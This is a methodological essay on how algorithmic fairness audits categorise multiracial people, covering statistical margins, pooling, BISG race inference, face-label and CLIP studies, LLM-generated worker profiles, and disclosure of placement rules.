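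The margin of error must also account for the number of people. The Eightfold audit counts applications, and the same person may have applied for many jobs. If each person sent four applications and the tool scored all four alike, the true margin would be twice the one calculated from applications. An auditor can avoid this mistake by using a bootstrap that resamples people together with all their applications.

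If the law needs a cut-off, it could use a minimum count instead of a share. For a selection rate near 50 percent, the formula gives these group sizes:

| Desired margin | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 |
| 5 points | 384 |
| 2 points | 2,401 |

Harver's multiracial group would meet even the strictest of these standards, but no single minimum number of applicants suits every tool. If a tool selected only 2 percent of applicants, 2,440 people would yield about 49 selections, and the margin of error would be more than a quarter of the selection rate. Setting minimums for expected selections and expected rejections would adapt better to different tools. An auditor should set these minimums before seeing the results, because setting them afterwards would be another way to choose the verdict.

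Groups below the minimum should still appear in the table with their counts and, where privacy allows, their rates. Readers could then combine a group's results from several audits.

### Pooling years or employers

An auditor can also enlarge a small group by pooling data from more than one year. If Harver had pooled two years with similar numbers, the margin of error for multiracial applicants would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.4 points. The Eightfold audit did pool two years, 2023 and 2024. Pooling assumes that neither the tool nor the applicants changed much over the period. If the vendor retrained the model halfway through, the pooled rate describes neither version, so an auditor should compare the years before merging them.

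Eticas instead recommends that audits use only the past 12 months of data, and only from hiring relevant to New York, so that results are current and comparable. Both aims are reasonable, but the two limits together would make small groups even smaller. An auditor could report the latest year for every group and add a multi-year figure for any group with too few people in that year.

Pooling data across employers raises harder problems. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers need not have hired for similar jobs. Suppose two employers each select half of their White applicants, but one selects 30 of 100 multiracial applicants and the other 70 of 100. The pooled multiracial selection rate is 50 percent and its ratio to the White rate is 1.00, although the ratio at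 the first employer is 0.60.

Pooling data from two employers can also create a disparity that exists at neither. Suppose one employer selects 20 percent of its applicants and the other 60 percent, regardless of race. If White applicants are divided evenly between them and 80 percent of multiracial applicants apply to the stricter one, the pooled selection rates are 40 percent for White applicants and 28 percent for multiracial applicants, a ratio of 0.70. An auditor can avoid both errors by comparing the groups within each employer and then averaging those comparisons. But Gerchick and colleagues report that readers of the published audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

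The city also allows invented or otherwise non-historical "test data" when there are too few real applicants for what it calls a statistically significant audit. It has set no standard for significance or requirements for the test data. Some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected used randomly generated scores. With such data, an auditor can make a multiracial group as large as they like, but the data contains no information about how the tool treats multiracial people.

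### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps every group in the analysis but moves uncertain rates towards an average. The smaller the group, the further its estimate moves:

estimated rate = b × group's own rate + (1 − b) × overall rate

b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is the typical spread of the true rates across groups. When a group is large, s is small and b is close to 1, so the estimate stays close to the group's own rate. As the group gets smaller, b falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the overall rate.

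The table applies this to three combinations of sex and race from the Harver audit, with τ set at 2 points, roughly the spread among the eight largest groups.

| Group | Applicants | Own rate | b | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 138 | 64.5% | 0.18 | 57.1% |
| Black men | 8,245 | 58.1% | 0.93 | 57.9% |
| Multiracial men | 1,273 | 50.6% | 0.67 | 52.2% |

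The method solves the benchmark problem without removing anyone. Native American or Alaska Native women no longer have the highest rate, and no group fails the four-fifths rule because of 138 people. But the ratio for multiracial men rises from 0.87 to 0.90, the edge of the summary's warning band. The tool's decisions are the same, so this rise comes entirely from the model.

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the auditor has no reason to expect any group's rate to be higher or lower than the others'. Its estimates are usually more accurate on average across all the groups than separate estimates would be. However, they can be less accurate for a group whose rate really is unusual, which is the kind of group an audit is meant to find. They also depend on τ, which measures how much the true rates vary between groups, and an audit with only seven racial categories cannot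 estimate τ precisely.

If an audit uses combination groups, the auditor could instead move the Black–White rate towards the midpoint of the Black and White rates. That seems more informative than using an average of all applicants, but it assumes that Black–White people fare somewhere between the two groups. If Leong is right that multiracial people face prejudices of their own, Black–White people may fare worse than both groups, and the adjustment would then understate their disadvantage.

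Suppose the earlier hiring example, in which the Black and White selection rates were 41 and 50 percent, had included only 20 Black–White applicants, and the algorithm had selected six of them, or 30 percent. With τ at 5 points, the partially pooled estimate is about 43 percent, so a group that fared worse than both of its component groups appears to fall between them. An auditor using this method should therefore report the observed rate and the number of applicants beside the estimate.

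## When race is inferred from names, addresses or faces

Many organisations that want to test an algorithm do not know the race of the people it affects. In the Harver audit, two thirds of the applicants had no recorded race, and LinkedIn knows the race of only about 6 percent of its US members. An evaluator can try to infer race from names and addresses or from photographs, but these rarely show whether someone is multiracial. Multiracial people can therefore be missing from the data as a group before the evaluator has chosen a placement rule.

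### Following one surname through BISG

A widely used method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Here r is a racial group, s is the person's surname and g is the area where they live. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people in group r who live in area g. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains that the Census Bureau publishes the first in its surname lists and that researchers calculate the second from census tables. The evaluator multiplies the two numbers for each group, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

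The 2010 surname table contains 162,254 surnames and covers 90 percent of the population, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023). The usual version of BISG uses six non-overlapping groups, which Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) list in *De-Biasing the Bias* as Hispanic and, among non-Hispanic people, White, Black, Asian American or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. BISG therefore puts all non-Hispanic multiracial people in one category and counts a Hispanic person who is both Black and White only as Hispanic.

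Suppose an applicant named Carrow lives in a neighbourhood of 4,000 people. The surname and all the figures in the table are invented.

| Group | Share of people named Carrow | Residents, out of the national group | Residents per million of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 2,000 of 200 million | 10 | 600 | 35.1% |
| Black | 33% | 1,200 of 40 million | 30 | 990 | 57.9% |
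| Hispanic | 3% | 400 of 50 million | 8 | 24 | 1.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1% | 150 of 15 million | 10 | 10 | 0.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1% | 10 of 2 million | 5 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Multiracial | 2% | 240 of 6 million | 40 | 80 | 4.7% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is White, but the address makes Black more likely. The result, 58 percent Black and 35 percent White, means that the applicant is probably either Black or White, and that BISG cannot determine which. It does not mean that the applicant is both. If the applicant is Black–White, the correct category is "multiracial", to which BISG assigns a probability of less than 5 percent.

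### Why BISG misses multiracial people

Surnames reveal little about mixed parentage, because many people take their surname from only one parent. If an Asian–White woman has her White father's surname, it gives no sign of her Asian ancestry, and the same is true of her mother if she took his surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names, and compared its accuracy for the same North Carolina women before and after their surnames changed. Women with the surname of a partner of another race made up 13.1 percent of Asian women and 5.8 percent of Hispanic women, and accounted for a large share of the method's lower accuracy for these groups. The study concerns wives, but many of their children have the same surnames.

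Addresses help most when a group is concentrated in particular places. Many American neighbourhoods are mostly White, Black or Hispanic, but very few are mostly multiracial. In the example, multiracial people are four times as concentrated in the neighbourhood as White people, but this raises the applicant's probability of being multiracial only from 2 to 4.7 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the neighbourhood would need about 3,000 multiracial residents instead of 240 for "multiracial" to become the most likely answer.

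BISG also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) disputes this because people tend to live near others who are demographically similar. The assumption seems especially doubtful for multiracial people. A multiracial person named Nguyen probably has an Asian parent, while one named Washington is more likely to have a Black parent. Their families may live in quite different places, but BISG uses the same geographic distribution for both.

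*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) found that standard BISG consistently has poor relative accuracy for small subpopulations. It improves the method with voter records that show where people with each surname live. The accuracy finding covers small groups in general, and a figure for multiracial people would be more useful here, but researchers may leave them out of their tests. For example, *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* includes a multiracial category in its BISG formula but then considers only the four major groups, to have more observations.

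Even without a measured figure, it is clear that an evaluator who assigns everyone to their most likely group will find almost no multiracial people, because "multiracial" will almost never have the highest probability. The evaluator will place most multiracial people in a single-race group, often the one their surname suggests. This amounts to folding them into that group, except that the evaluator doesn't know who they are.

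An evaluator who switches from 2010 census tables to newer ones could give many people a higher multiracial probability even though nothing about them has changed. The census count of non-Hispanic multiracial people more than doubled between 2010 and 2020, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it coded answers.

### Small errors in the probabilities, large errors in the rates

An evaluator can avoid assigning people to groups by using the probabilities as weights. The estimated selection rate for group j is:

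Σ (pᵢⱼ × dᵢ) / Σ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i belongs to group j, and dᵢ is 1 if the algorithm selected that person and 0 otherwise. The applicant named Carrow adds 0.58 to the size of the Black group and, if selected, 0.58 to the number of Black people selected.

Weighting can estimate the size of the multiracial group correctly and still get its selection rate wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants are multiracial and the algorithm selects 30 percent of them, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. If names and addresses don't help identify who is multiracial, each applicant is assigned a 3 percent probability of being multiracial. These weights add up to 300, the correct total. But the group's estimated selection rate is 49.4 percent, the same as the rate for all applicants, so the 20-point gap disappears from the estimate.

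Better probabilities may not help much. Suppose the inputs give multiracial applicants an average probability of 6 percent of being multiracial, twice their share of the population. Multiracial applicants then account for only 18 of the 300 units of weight, and other applicants account for the remaining 282. If the probabilities are otherwise unrelated to selection, the estimated selection rate is 48.8 percent, still almost 19 points too high.

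Wastvedt and colleagues derived a formula for this kind of error. For a selection rate in a large sample, it is:

error = [ν(1 − ν_W) × ε − ν_W(1 − ν) × ε′] / q

In this formula, ν is the overall selection rate, ν_W is the weighted estimate for the group and q is the group's true share of the population. ε is the average error in the group probabilities among people the algorithm selected, and ε′ is the average error among people it rejected. When every applicant is assigned a 3 percent probability of being multiracial, the probabilities overstate the multiracial share of selected applicants by 1.2 percentage points and understate their share of rejected applicants by about the same amount. These two small errors make the estimated selection rate 19.4 percentage points too high.

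Errors in inferring race distort estimates more for smaller groups because the calculation divides by the group's share of the population. When selection rates are near 50 percent, an average error of one percentage point among selected people changes the estimate by about 8 points for a group that makes up 3 percent of the population, but by only 0.4 points for a group that makes up 60 percent.

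Evaluators cannot observe ε and ε′ without knowing people's race, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range of disparities. For multiracial people, this range may be too wide to support any conclusion, but reporting it would still be better than presenting 49.4 percent as a reliable estimate.

### LinkedIn's six probabilities

LinkedIn tests ranking algorithms with Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE), a system that uses these weights and never assigns a member to a racial group (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). One team uses surnames and ZIP-code areas to calculate six BISG probabilities for each member, including one for "Multiple", and combines them with answers from a voluntary survey. A second team holds the algorithm's results.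 The teams match their records without revealing members' identities to each other, and the first team calculates weighted sums from the second team's encrypted results. The system decrypts only the group figures and deletes the data on individual members.

With PPRE, LinkedIn does not have to assign multiracial members to a single-race group or keep a file that wrongly lists a Black–White member as Black. PPRE also makes it hard for someone who gains access to one team's data to connect a member's name, probable race and results.

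LinkedIn's system still has the weaknesses of BISG. The category "Multiple" does not show which races a person belongs to, so LinkedIn cannot count multiracial members in each of their groups or compare Black–White members with Asian–White ones. The survey data does not help, because each record in the system contains only one of the six categories.

The system's privacy protection also affects small groups the most. To hide individual survey answers, it randomly changes 5.26 percent of them to another category. If 300 of 10,000 respondents were multiracial, about 284 of them would keep the label "Multiple", and about 102 of the other 9,700 would receive it by chance. Roughly a quarter of the people labelled "Multiple" would therefore not be multiracial. Analysts know the error rate and could correct the totals, but the correction would add uncertainty to estimates for an already small group.

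Osoba and colleagues report two tests of working algorithms. In the test of a system that ranks members, they merged the six categories into two to get more data per group. One group was Black, Hispanic and Native American members, whom they call historically marginalised, and the other was everyone else. The first group does not include "Multiple", so a Black–White member's probability of being multiracial apparently counted towards the second group, along with White and Asian members. They found no significant evidence that the system ranked either group unfairly.

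The other test, of a system that recommends items to members, kept all six categories. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped, which LinkedIn treats as a sign of low bias. However, these intervals account for sampling variation but not for errors in the race probabilities. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose names and addresses are not typical of any group contribute almost equally to every group's result, which pulls measured disparities towards zero. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the system treats multiracial members equally.

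The paper compares the probabilities with members' survey answers but gives no separate accuracy figure for "Multiple". It also estimates the share of each group in senior jobs, in a table that has a row for Pacific Islanders but none for "Multiple".

For multiracial members, the survey answers may be a better starting point than the probabilities, because they come from people who said they were multiracial, while most of the weight in a probability-based estimate comes from people who are not. However, LinkedIn rejected an evaluation based on survey respondents alone because they differ from other members. When it tried to correct for this, it found the right direction of bias but could not reliably estimate the size.

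### One label for each face

Face datasets usually record observed race, which annotators assign by looking at a photograph and choosing one category. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Zaid Khan and Yun Fu examined how consistent these labels are across four datasets designed or adopted for fairness testing. All four had labels for Black, White, Asian and South Asian faces. They trained a classifier on each dataset to predict the labels from the faces, then tested it on the other three.

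| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on the datasets it wasn't trained on, even though the categories had equivalent names. One possible reason is that the datasets contain different kinds of faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on the four complete datasets did. This suggests that annotators of different datasets followed different rules for assigning race.

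In two of the datasets, which contain several photographs of each person, the classifiers agreed about some people in almost every picture and kept disagreeing about others, so the disagreements were not random. Agreement was highest on faces labelled Black (an average score of 0.78) and lowest on faces labelled White (0.62), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

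Khan and Fu suspect that the high score for Black faces reflects a narrow stereotype in the training data. In an additional test, agreement was 0.89 for Gambian faces but 0.58 for Ethiopian ones, and 0.96 for Korean faces but 0.47 for Filipino ones. Each of these groups had only 32 to 49 photographs, so the scores are rough, but the differences are large.

The labels did not include a multiracial category, so the experiment cannot show how classifiers treat multiracial people. But classifiers that disagree about Filipino and Ethiopian faces may well disagree about many multiracial faces too. An evaluator's choice of training dataset could then determine which group a Black–White person is assigned to.

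Khan and Fu argue that racial categories can never represent multiracial people, even if datasets add more of them. This is true when each face gets only one label, but a dataset could record observed race better by keeping every annotator's answer or letting annotators mark several races. To test whether software works equally well for people who identify as multiracial, the dataset's creators would have to ask the people in the photographs how they identify.

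### Morphed faces and hypodescent in CLIP

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP's racial labels follow hypodescent. CLIP is an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Other developers have used it to classify images and to train image generators.

The researchers started with studio photographs of people who identified as Asian, Black, Latino or White. They used an image generator to blend each minority face into a White face of the same sex, in steps of 5 percent. They made 1,000 of these series for each of six combinations of race and sex. For every image, they checked whether CLIP matched it more closely with "a photo of a White person" or with the same phrase for the minority group.

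The table shows how often CLIP preferred the minority label. The column headings give the minority face's share of the blend.

| Series | 75% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6% | 92.9% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 52.7% |
| Latina–White women | 92.2% | 81.5% | 75.8% | 71.4% | 50.3% |
| Black–White women | 97.6% | 79.7% | 69.7% | 58.2% | 18.6% |
| Black–White men | 96.5% | 67.5% | 53.8% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
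| Asian–White men | 84.4% | 55.3% | 47.2% | 40.1% | 11.1% |
| Latino–White men | 77.4% | 52.7% | 45.2% | 39.2% | 19.9% |

At the midpoint, CLIP chose the minority label far more often than the White label for all three groups of women. The results for men were much closer to even. CLIP chose the White label slightly more often for Asian–White and Latino–White men, and the Black label 53.8 percent of the time for Black–White men. Wolfe and colleagues count this last result as hypodescent, but it is weak evidence. With 1,000 independent series, the margin of error would be about 3 points, and the true margin is probably wider because the researchers used many of the original photographs more than once.

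In studies of human observers, hypodescent has been stronger for men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that CLIP differs because its training captions describe women's appearance more often, or because the training data contains too few minority women. They did not test either explanation.

If CLIP labelled real faces as it did the blended ones, an evaluator using it would put nearly nine in ten Asian–White women in the Asian group, but fewer than half of Asian–White men. Any comparison of Asian women with Asian men would then involve groups with very different shares of multiracial people.

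CLIP may also have underused the White label in general, not just for mixed faces. In an earlier test by its developers, CLIP assigned "White" to only 58.3 percent of the people whom annotators had labelled White, but assigned the matching label to 91.3 percent of people in other groups. That tendency would make minority labels more likely at the midpoint even if the model had learned nothing specific about multiracial people. Wolfe and colleagues offer a related explanation, that CLIP treats White as the default race. Across the series of Black–White male faces, the match with "White" hardly changed and stayed close to the match with "person", while the match with "Black" rose and fell.

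The main result also depends on a forced choice between two labels. When the researchers added "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race", CLIP on average matched the intermediate faces in the Black–White male series more closely with "mixed race" than with either "Black" or "White". The match with "mixed race" should have peaked at the midpoint if CLIP had detected a blend of features, but it was higher for faces closer to the Black end, so CLIP seems to have associated the label with something closer to "not quite White".

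The more closely a face in the Black–White series matched "Black", the more closely it also tended to match unpleasant words such as "murder" and "poison", with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. In the Asian–White series, faces that were closer matches for "Asian" tended to be closer matches for pleasant words, and the Latino–White series showed almost no relationship. A multiracial person's face could therefore be associated with different words depending on which racial label it resembled.

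Morphed faces are a limited substitute for multiracial people. A 50 percent blend is the midpoint between two images in the generator's internal representation. A person with one Black and one White parent may not look like that midpoint, because multiracial people vary widely in appearance, even within one family. The generator may also introduce biases, such as lightening darker skin. A morph has no self-identified race, so no label for it is correct or incorrect. The experiment also included only blends with White faces, so it left out combinations such as Black–Asian.

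The findings come from one version of a model released in 2021 and may not hold for current systems. An evaluator considering a newer model could repeat the test with photographs of people who identify as multiracial, and offer the model several labels. The test should also include single-race faces, to separate hypodescent from a general tendency to underuse the label "White".

### People invented by language models

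Designers and researchers increasingly use language models to invent users, customers and job applicants. If none of these invented people are multiracial, a fairness test that uses them cannot measure how a product treats multiracial people. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, which they generated with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. These models are no longer recent.

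The models could give each worker several racial or ethnic labels but did so for fewer than 1 percent. The paper describes this as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity and puts the shortfall at 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the occupation. The "fewer than 1 percent" is a straightforward count, but the size of the shortfall depends on an unusual baseline:

multi-race share = max(0, White % + Black % + Asian % + Hispanic % − 100)

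The formula uses percentages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and assumes that if they add up to more than 100, the excess consists of people who belong to several groups. But according to the bureau's *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity*, the figures for White, Black and Asian workers exclude people who report two or more races. Hispanic workers are counted in those figures and again under Hispanic. A Hispanic worker who reports only White therefore raises the total above 100, and a non-Hispanic Black–White worker is left out of it.

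Suppose an occupation has 100 workers: 60 non-Hispanic White, 10 non-Hispanic Black, 5 non-Hispanic Asian, 20 Hispanic who report only White, and 5 non-Hispanic Black–White. The published figures would be 80 percent White, 10 percent Black, 5 percent Asian and 20 percent Hispanic. They add up to 115, and the excess over 100 gives a multiracial baseline of 15 percent. If the five Black–White workers had reported only Black, the baseline would rise to 20 percent, even though the occupation would have fewer multiracial workers.

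In general, the baseline equals the Hispanic share minus the share of workers who report two or more races or a race outside the three listed. For cooks, the paper puts the multi-race share at about 33 percent, and Data USA reports that 34.3 percent were Hispanic in 2024. In an appendix, van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that Hispanic workers who also report a race largely drive the baseline, and that the gap is less informative about combinations such as Black and White. The problem is more serious than they acknowledge, because non-Hispanic workers who report two races can only lower the baseline.

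The models probably generate too few multiracial people, but the shortfall is likely much smaller than 10 to 40 points. A model that labels fewer than 1 percent of workers as multiracial is only a few points below the 3.4 percent in the Census Bureau's 2019 survey. Most of the larger gap comes from models labeling workers "Hispanic" without adding a race. People also give only "Hispanic" on forms that combine race and ethnicity in one question, so it is not clearly an error.

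The models often repeated the most common type of worker, which is one likely reason for the shortage of multiracial workers. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek gave 97 percent of workers the same racial label. Rare groups disappear from output like this, whether or not the model has learned anything specific about them. Repetition may not fully explain the shortage, because Gemini's racial labels were about as varied as the real workforce, yet labels with more than one race remained rare across the four models. The researchers used only one prompt, with a single "ethnicity" field, so different wording might produce more multiracial workers.

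An evaluator could get a better baseline by calculating the share of Black–White or Asian–White workers in each occupation directly from the individual records of the American Community Survey.

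## Reporting the choice so that others can judge it

Readers can judge a placement rule only if they know which one the evaluator used. Fairness researchers have seldom reported it, which leaves them free to pick whichever rule gives the result they prefer. A paragraph and a few counts are enough for a good disclosure.

### What published studies disclose

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that discussed race at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, between 2018 and 2020. Twenty-four used specific racial categories, 12 left the categories abstract, and 24 mentioned race without formalising it. Only 3 of the 24 papers with specific categories disclosed how the researchers classified multiracial people. One put them under a "mixed" label, one included them in "other", and one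 excluded them.

The 24 papers used 14 different classification schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, compared Black people with White people, which leaves no obvious place for someone who is both. Eight papers used more than two racial categories, in nine different schemes. None of the 60 papers used the exact categories of the US census.

Two of the papers that give no rule for placing multiracial people did not need one, because they sorted people by skin tone. Other researchers may have had data with only one race per person, but they could still have told readers that the data did not show who was multiracial.

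Authors seldom explained their racial categories at all. Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for the scheme they used. Across the whole sample, 13 papers gave reasons, which Abdu and colleagues sorted into five kinds:

| Reason for the categories | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the setting | 5 | The categories reflect racial divisions in the United States |
| Available data | 4 | A city attorney's office had already combined race and ethnicity |
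| Technical limits | 4 | Some algorithms accept only two groups |
| Earlier research | 4 | Dermatologists use the same scale of skin types |
| Scientific rigour | 3 | Different coders can apply the categories consistently |

Technical reasons tend to favour fewer categories, which makes it more likely that multiracial people will not appear as a group. Abdu and colleagues argue that researchers justifying their categories should always explain why those categories suit the setting, whatever their other reasons.

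The sample covers only one conference in its first three years, and the first author alone selected and coded the papers. She looked only at the papers, so she could have missed explanations in supplementary files. Abdu and colleagues do not claim their results apply to other research, and they note that the conference has since become more self-critical. Still, researchers at a conference devoted to fairness had more reason than most to describe the racial groups they used.

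A later count covers more papers but only one dataset with race labels. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found 69 publications that used the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida, and could work out how researchers had handled race in 59 of them. Those researchers used eight methods. They discarded some racial groups in 38 publications, merged groups in 20, and kept every group as recorded in one. Of the 59 publications, 53 ended up with just two groups.

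Those papers date from 2021 or earlier. Simson, Fabris and Kern also checked papers from 2023 and found that practices had largely stayed the same, except that many researchers had started using Folktables. That change makes disclosure easier, because Folktables, unlike COMPAS, records who is multiracial.

It is unclear whether disclosure has improved since then. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of how AI researchers discuss race, covers ten publication venues but codes only titles and abstracts. Researchers usually describe placement rules in the body of a paper, where this survey would not have found them.

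A useful disclosure can be short. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied how late reporting of race distorts measured health disparities among 5.3 million US patients. They included a "Multiracial" category, but they sorted the clinics' entries with simple text-matching rules and warned that these probably missed more multiracial patients than patients of other groups. If a patient's race appeared more than once, they used the first entry. They classified 0.89 percent of patients, about 47,000 people, as multiracial. Their main table of errors in disparity estimates has no multiracial column, so readers don't learn how late reporting affected the estimates for multiracial patients.

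*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) examined public attitudes rather than evaluating an algorithm. It reports that 53 of its 1,193 participants were multiracial and that they were counted as "Non-White", and it gives simplicity, statistical power and consistency with earlier research as the reasons. Readers who dislike the grouping can still see what it was and whom it affected.

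### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Abdu and colleagues point out that researchers can defend several rules for categorising a Black–White person, such as leaving them out, folding them into one group or counting them in both. Statisticians call this freedom analytic flexibility. It becomes a problem when researchers choose a rule after seeing the results and don't tell readers about the alternatives.

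This can distort a result even when the evaluator is honest. Suppose a company's analyst drops multiracial applicants, finds that the hiring tool passes the four-fifths rule and stops there. If the tool had failed, the analyst might have reconsidered the racial categories, found a good argument for a single mixed category and run the test again. Each decision would be reasonable, but the analyst would have questioned the method only after an unwelcome result. In the earlier example with 8,000 applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 depending on the placement rule, so an analyst who tried several rules would have had a good chance of finding one that passed.

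Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call the deliberate version "fairness hacking" and compare it with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. A company might do it to show no disparity, or a critic to show one. They discuss two forms: changing which attributes, such as age or race, the analyst tests, and searching for a favourable fairness metric. They do not discuss multiracial people, but an analyst could misuse placement rules in the same way, without changing the attribute or the metric.

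In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much an evaluator can change a fairness score without changing the model. They trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether someone has public health insurance, then evaluated each in 28 ways. Some evaluations kept nine racial groups separate, while others compared White people with everyone else, including everyone of "Two or More Races". The evaluations also differed in whether they excluded small groups and in which people they covered, such as only US citizens or only residents of Los Angeles County.

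The score was the largest gap between groups in either true or false positive rates, ranging from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap). For 94.5 percent of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 when the researchers kept all the groups separate and used the full test data, but 0 under another evaluation.

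These swings probably exaggerate the effect of racial categories alone. The smallest group made up about 0.01 percent of the data, so one or two people could produce an enormous gap when the evaluation kept the groups separate. The study also did not test folding multiracial people into another group or counting them in every group they belong to. But it shows that a single fairness score means little unless readers know how the evaluator formed the groups.

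The choice of groups can also determine which model looks fairest. Simson, Fabris and Kern compared 13 models on a bank-marketing dataset that earlier researchers had prepared in seven ways, for instance by dividing customers at different ages. The models' rankings on predictive performance were similar across the seven versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but their rankings on fairness had an average correlation of only 0.04. The dataset has no race column, so this is evidence about defining groups in general, but a developer who selects a model by its fairness score could face the same problem with race.

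### Mickel's questions, applied to COMPAS

Mickel, who ran the retraining experiment described earlier, also developed CIRCSheets, a form for documenting racial categories. Dataset and model developers use it to explain why they chose their categories, how people came to be in them, and whether the categories make sense in the places where others will use the data. Mickel refined the form in conversations with scholars of sociology, Black studies and Latinx studies.

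Several questions concern multiracial people. The table paraphrases them and gives the answers for COMPAS, based on the sheet that Mickel completed.

| Question | Answer for COMPAS |
|---|---|
| Who decides which category a person belongs to? | Unknown |
| Can a person have more than one category? | Not in the dataset |
| Could people choose more than one when the data was collected? | Unknown |
| Where do multiracial people go? | Unknown, but possibly "Other" or one of their races |
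| Does someone who is Hispanic and Black count as multiracial? | Unknown |
| Does ethnicity take priority over race? | Unknown, although "Hispanic" is one of the race values |
| Whom do the categories represent poorly? | Multiracial people, including many Afro-Latino people |

The most important answers are missing because the people who created the records did not document them. Mickel cites Hanna and colleagues, who observed that nobody knew why the data used these categories or how officials had assigned defendants to them. They also noted that a person's recorded race can change within the same police department.

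Even a mostly blank sheet is useful because researchers can see from it that a result for "African-American" defendants applies to people whom someone recorded that way, and that they cannot test any other placement rule. If the 59 COMPAS publications had included such a sheet, they would also have mentioned multiracial defendants, if only to explain that these defendants could not be identified.

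CIRCSheets has no questions about how many people are in each combination or how the results change under another rule. An evaluator could answer every question and still have chosen the rule after seeing the results. Mickel also warns that the form will do less good if developers treat it as one more checklist. There is no evidence yet on whether it changes what developers do.

### A reporting procedure

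An evaluator should start by quoting the question about race and its possible answers exactly as people saw them, and stating whether people could choose more than one. The report should also identify who answered the question and describe any changes to the data before the evaluator received it. If some of this is unknown, the evaluator should say so.

The evaluator should next fix the main placement rule, before looking at the algorithm's decisions. The evaluator can look at the race columns first, because the number of Black–White applicants does not reveal how many the algorithm selected. The written plan should give the reason for the rule and specify the reference group, how Hispanic people will be classified and the minimum size for a group to get its own result. Meding and Hagendorff describe how researchers guard against p-hacking by registering their plans with a neutral party.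 An auditor could do the same, or give the client a dated copy of the plan before receiving the decisions.

Evaluators who have already seen the results, for example because they are reanalysing a well-known dataset, cannot fix a categorisation rule in advance. They can say so and report the results under every plausible rule with equal prominence. Auditors who repeat an audit each year should keep the previous year's rule or, if they change it, report that year's results under both rules.

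The most useful thing to publish is a table with the number of people in each racial combination and the number the algorithm selected. For the invented hiring data, this table has five rows, and a reader can use it to recalculate the selection rates under exclusion, folding, a single mixed category, combination groups, fractional assignment or counting in every group. Only the best-single-race rule requires more information. To calculate true positive rates, a reader also needs the number of qualified people in each combination and how many of them the algorithm selected.

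Publishing these counts leaves evaluators little to gain from choosing a convenient rule, because anyone can apply a different one. But seven racial categories allow 127 combinations, and some will contain only one or two people. The evaluator can merge the rarest combinations into one row with a precise name, such as "all other combinations of two or more races", and withhold figures that would reveal an individual's result.

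The evaluator should then show the main result alongside the results under the other plausible rules. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern recommend a larger version of this, called a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and examine how the results vary. Varying only how multiracial people are categorised takes just a handful of calculations. The evaluator should also give each result a margin of error and publish the code that prepared the data. Simson, Fabris and Kern could find source code for only 39 percent of the 280 dataset uses they examined.

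If the evaluator reports several results, companies and critics can each quote the one they prefer, so the evaluator needs to choose a main rule in advance. The evaluator also shouldn't base the verdict on how many rules the algorithm passes under, because some rules fit the suspected cause of a disparity much better than others. If the verdict changes with the rule, the evaluator should state that in the summary as prominently as the verdict.

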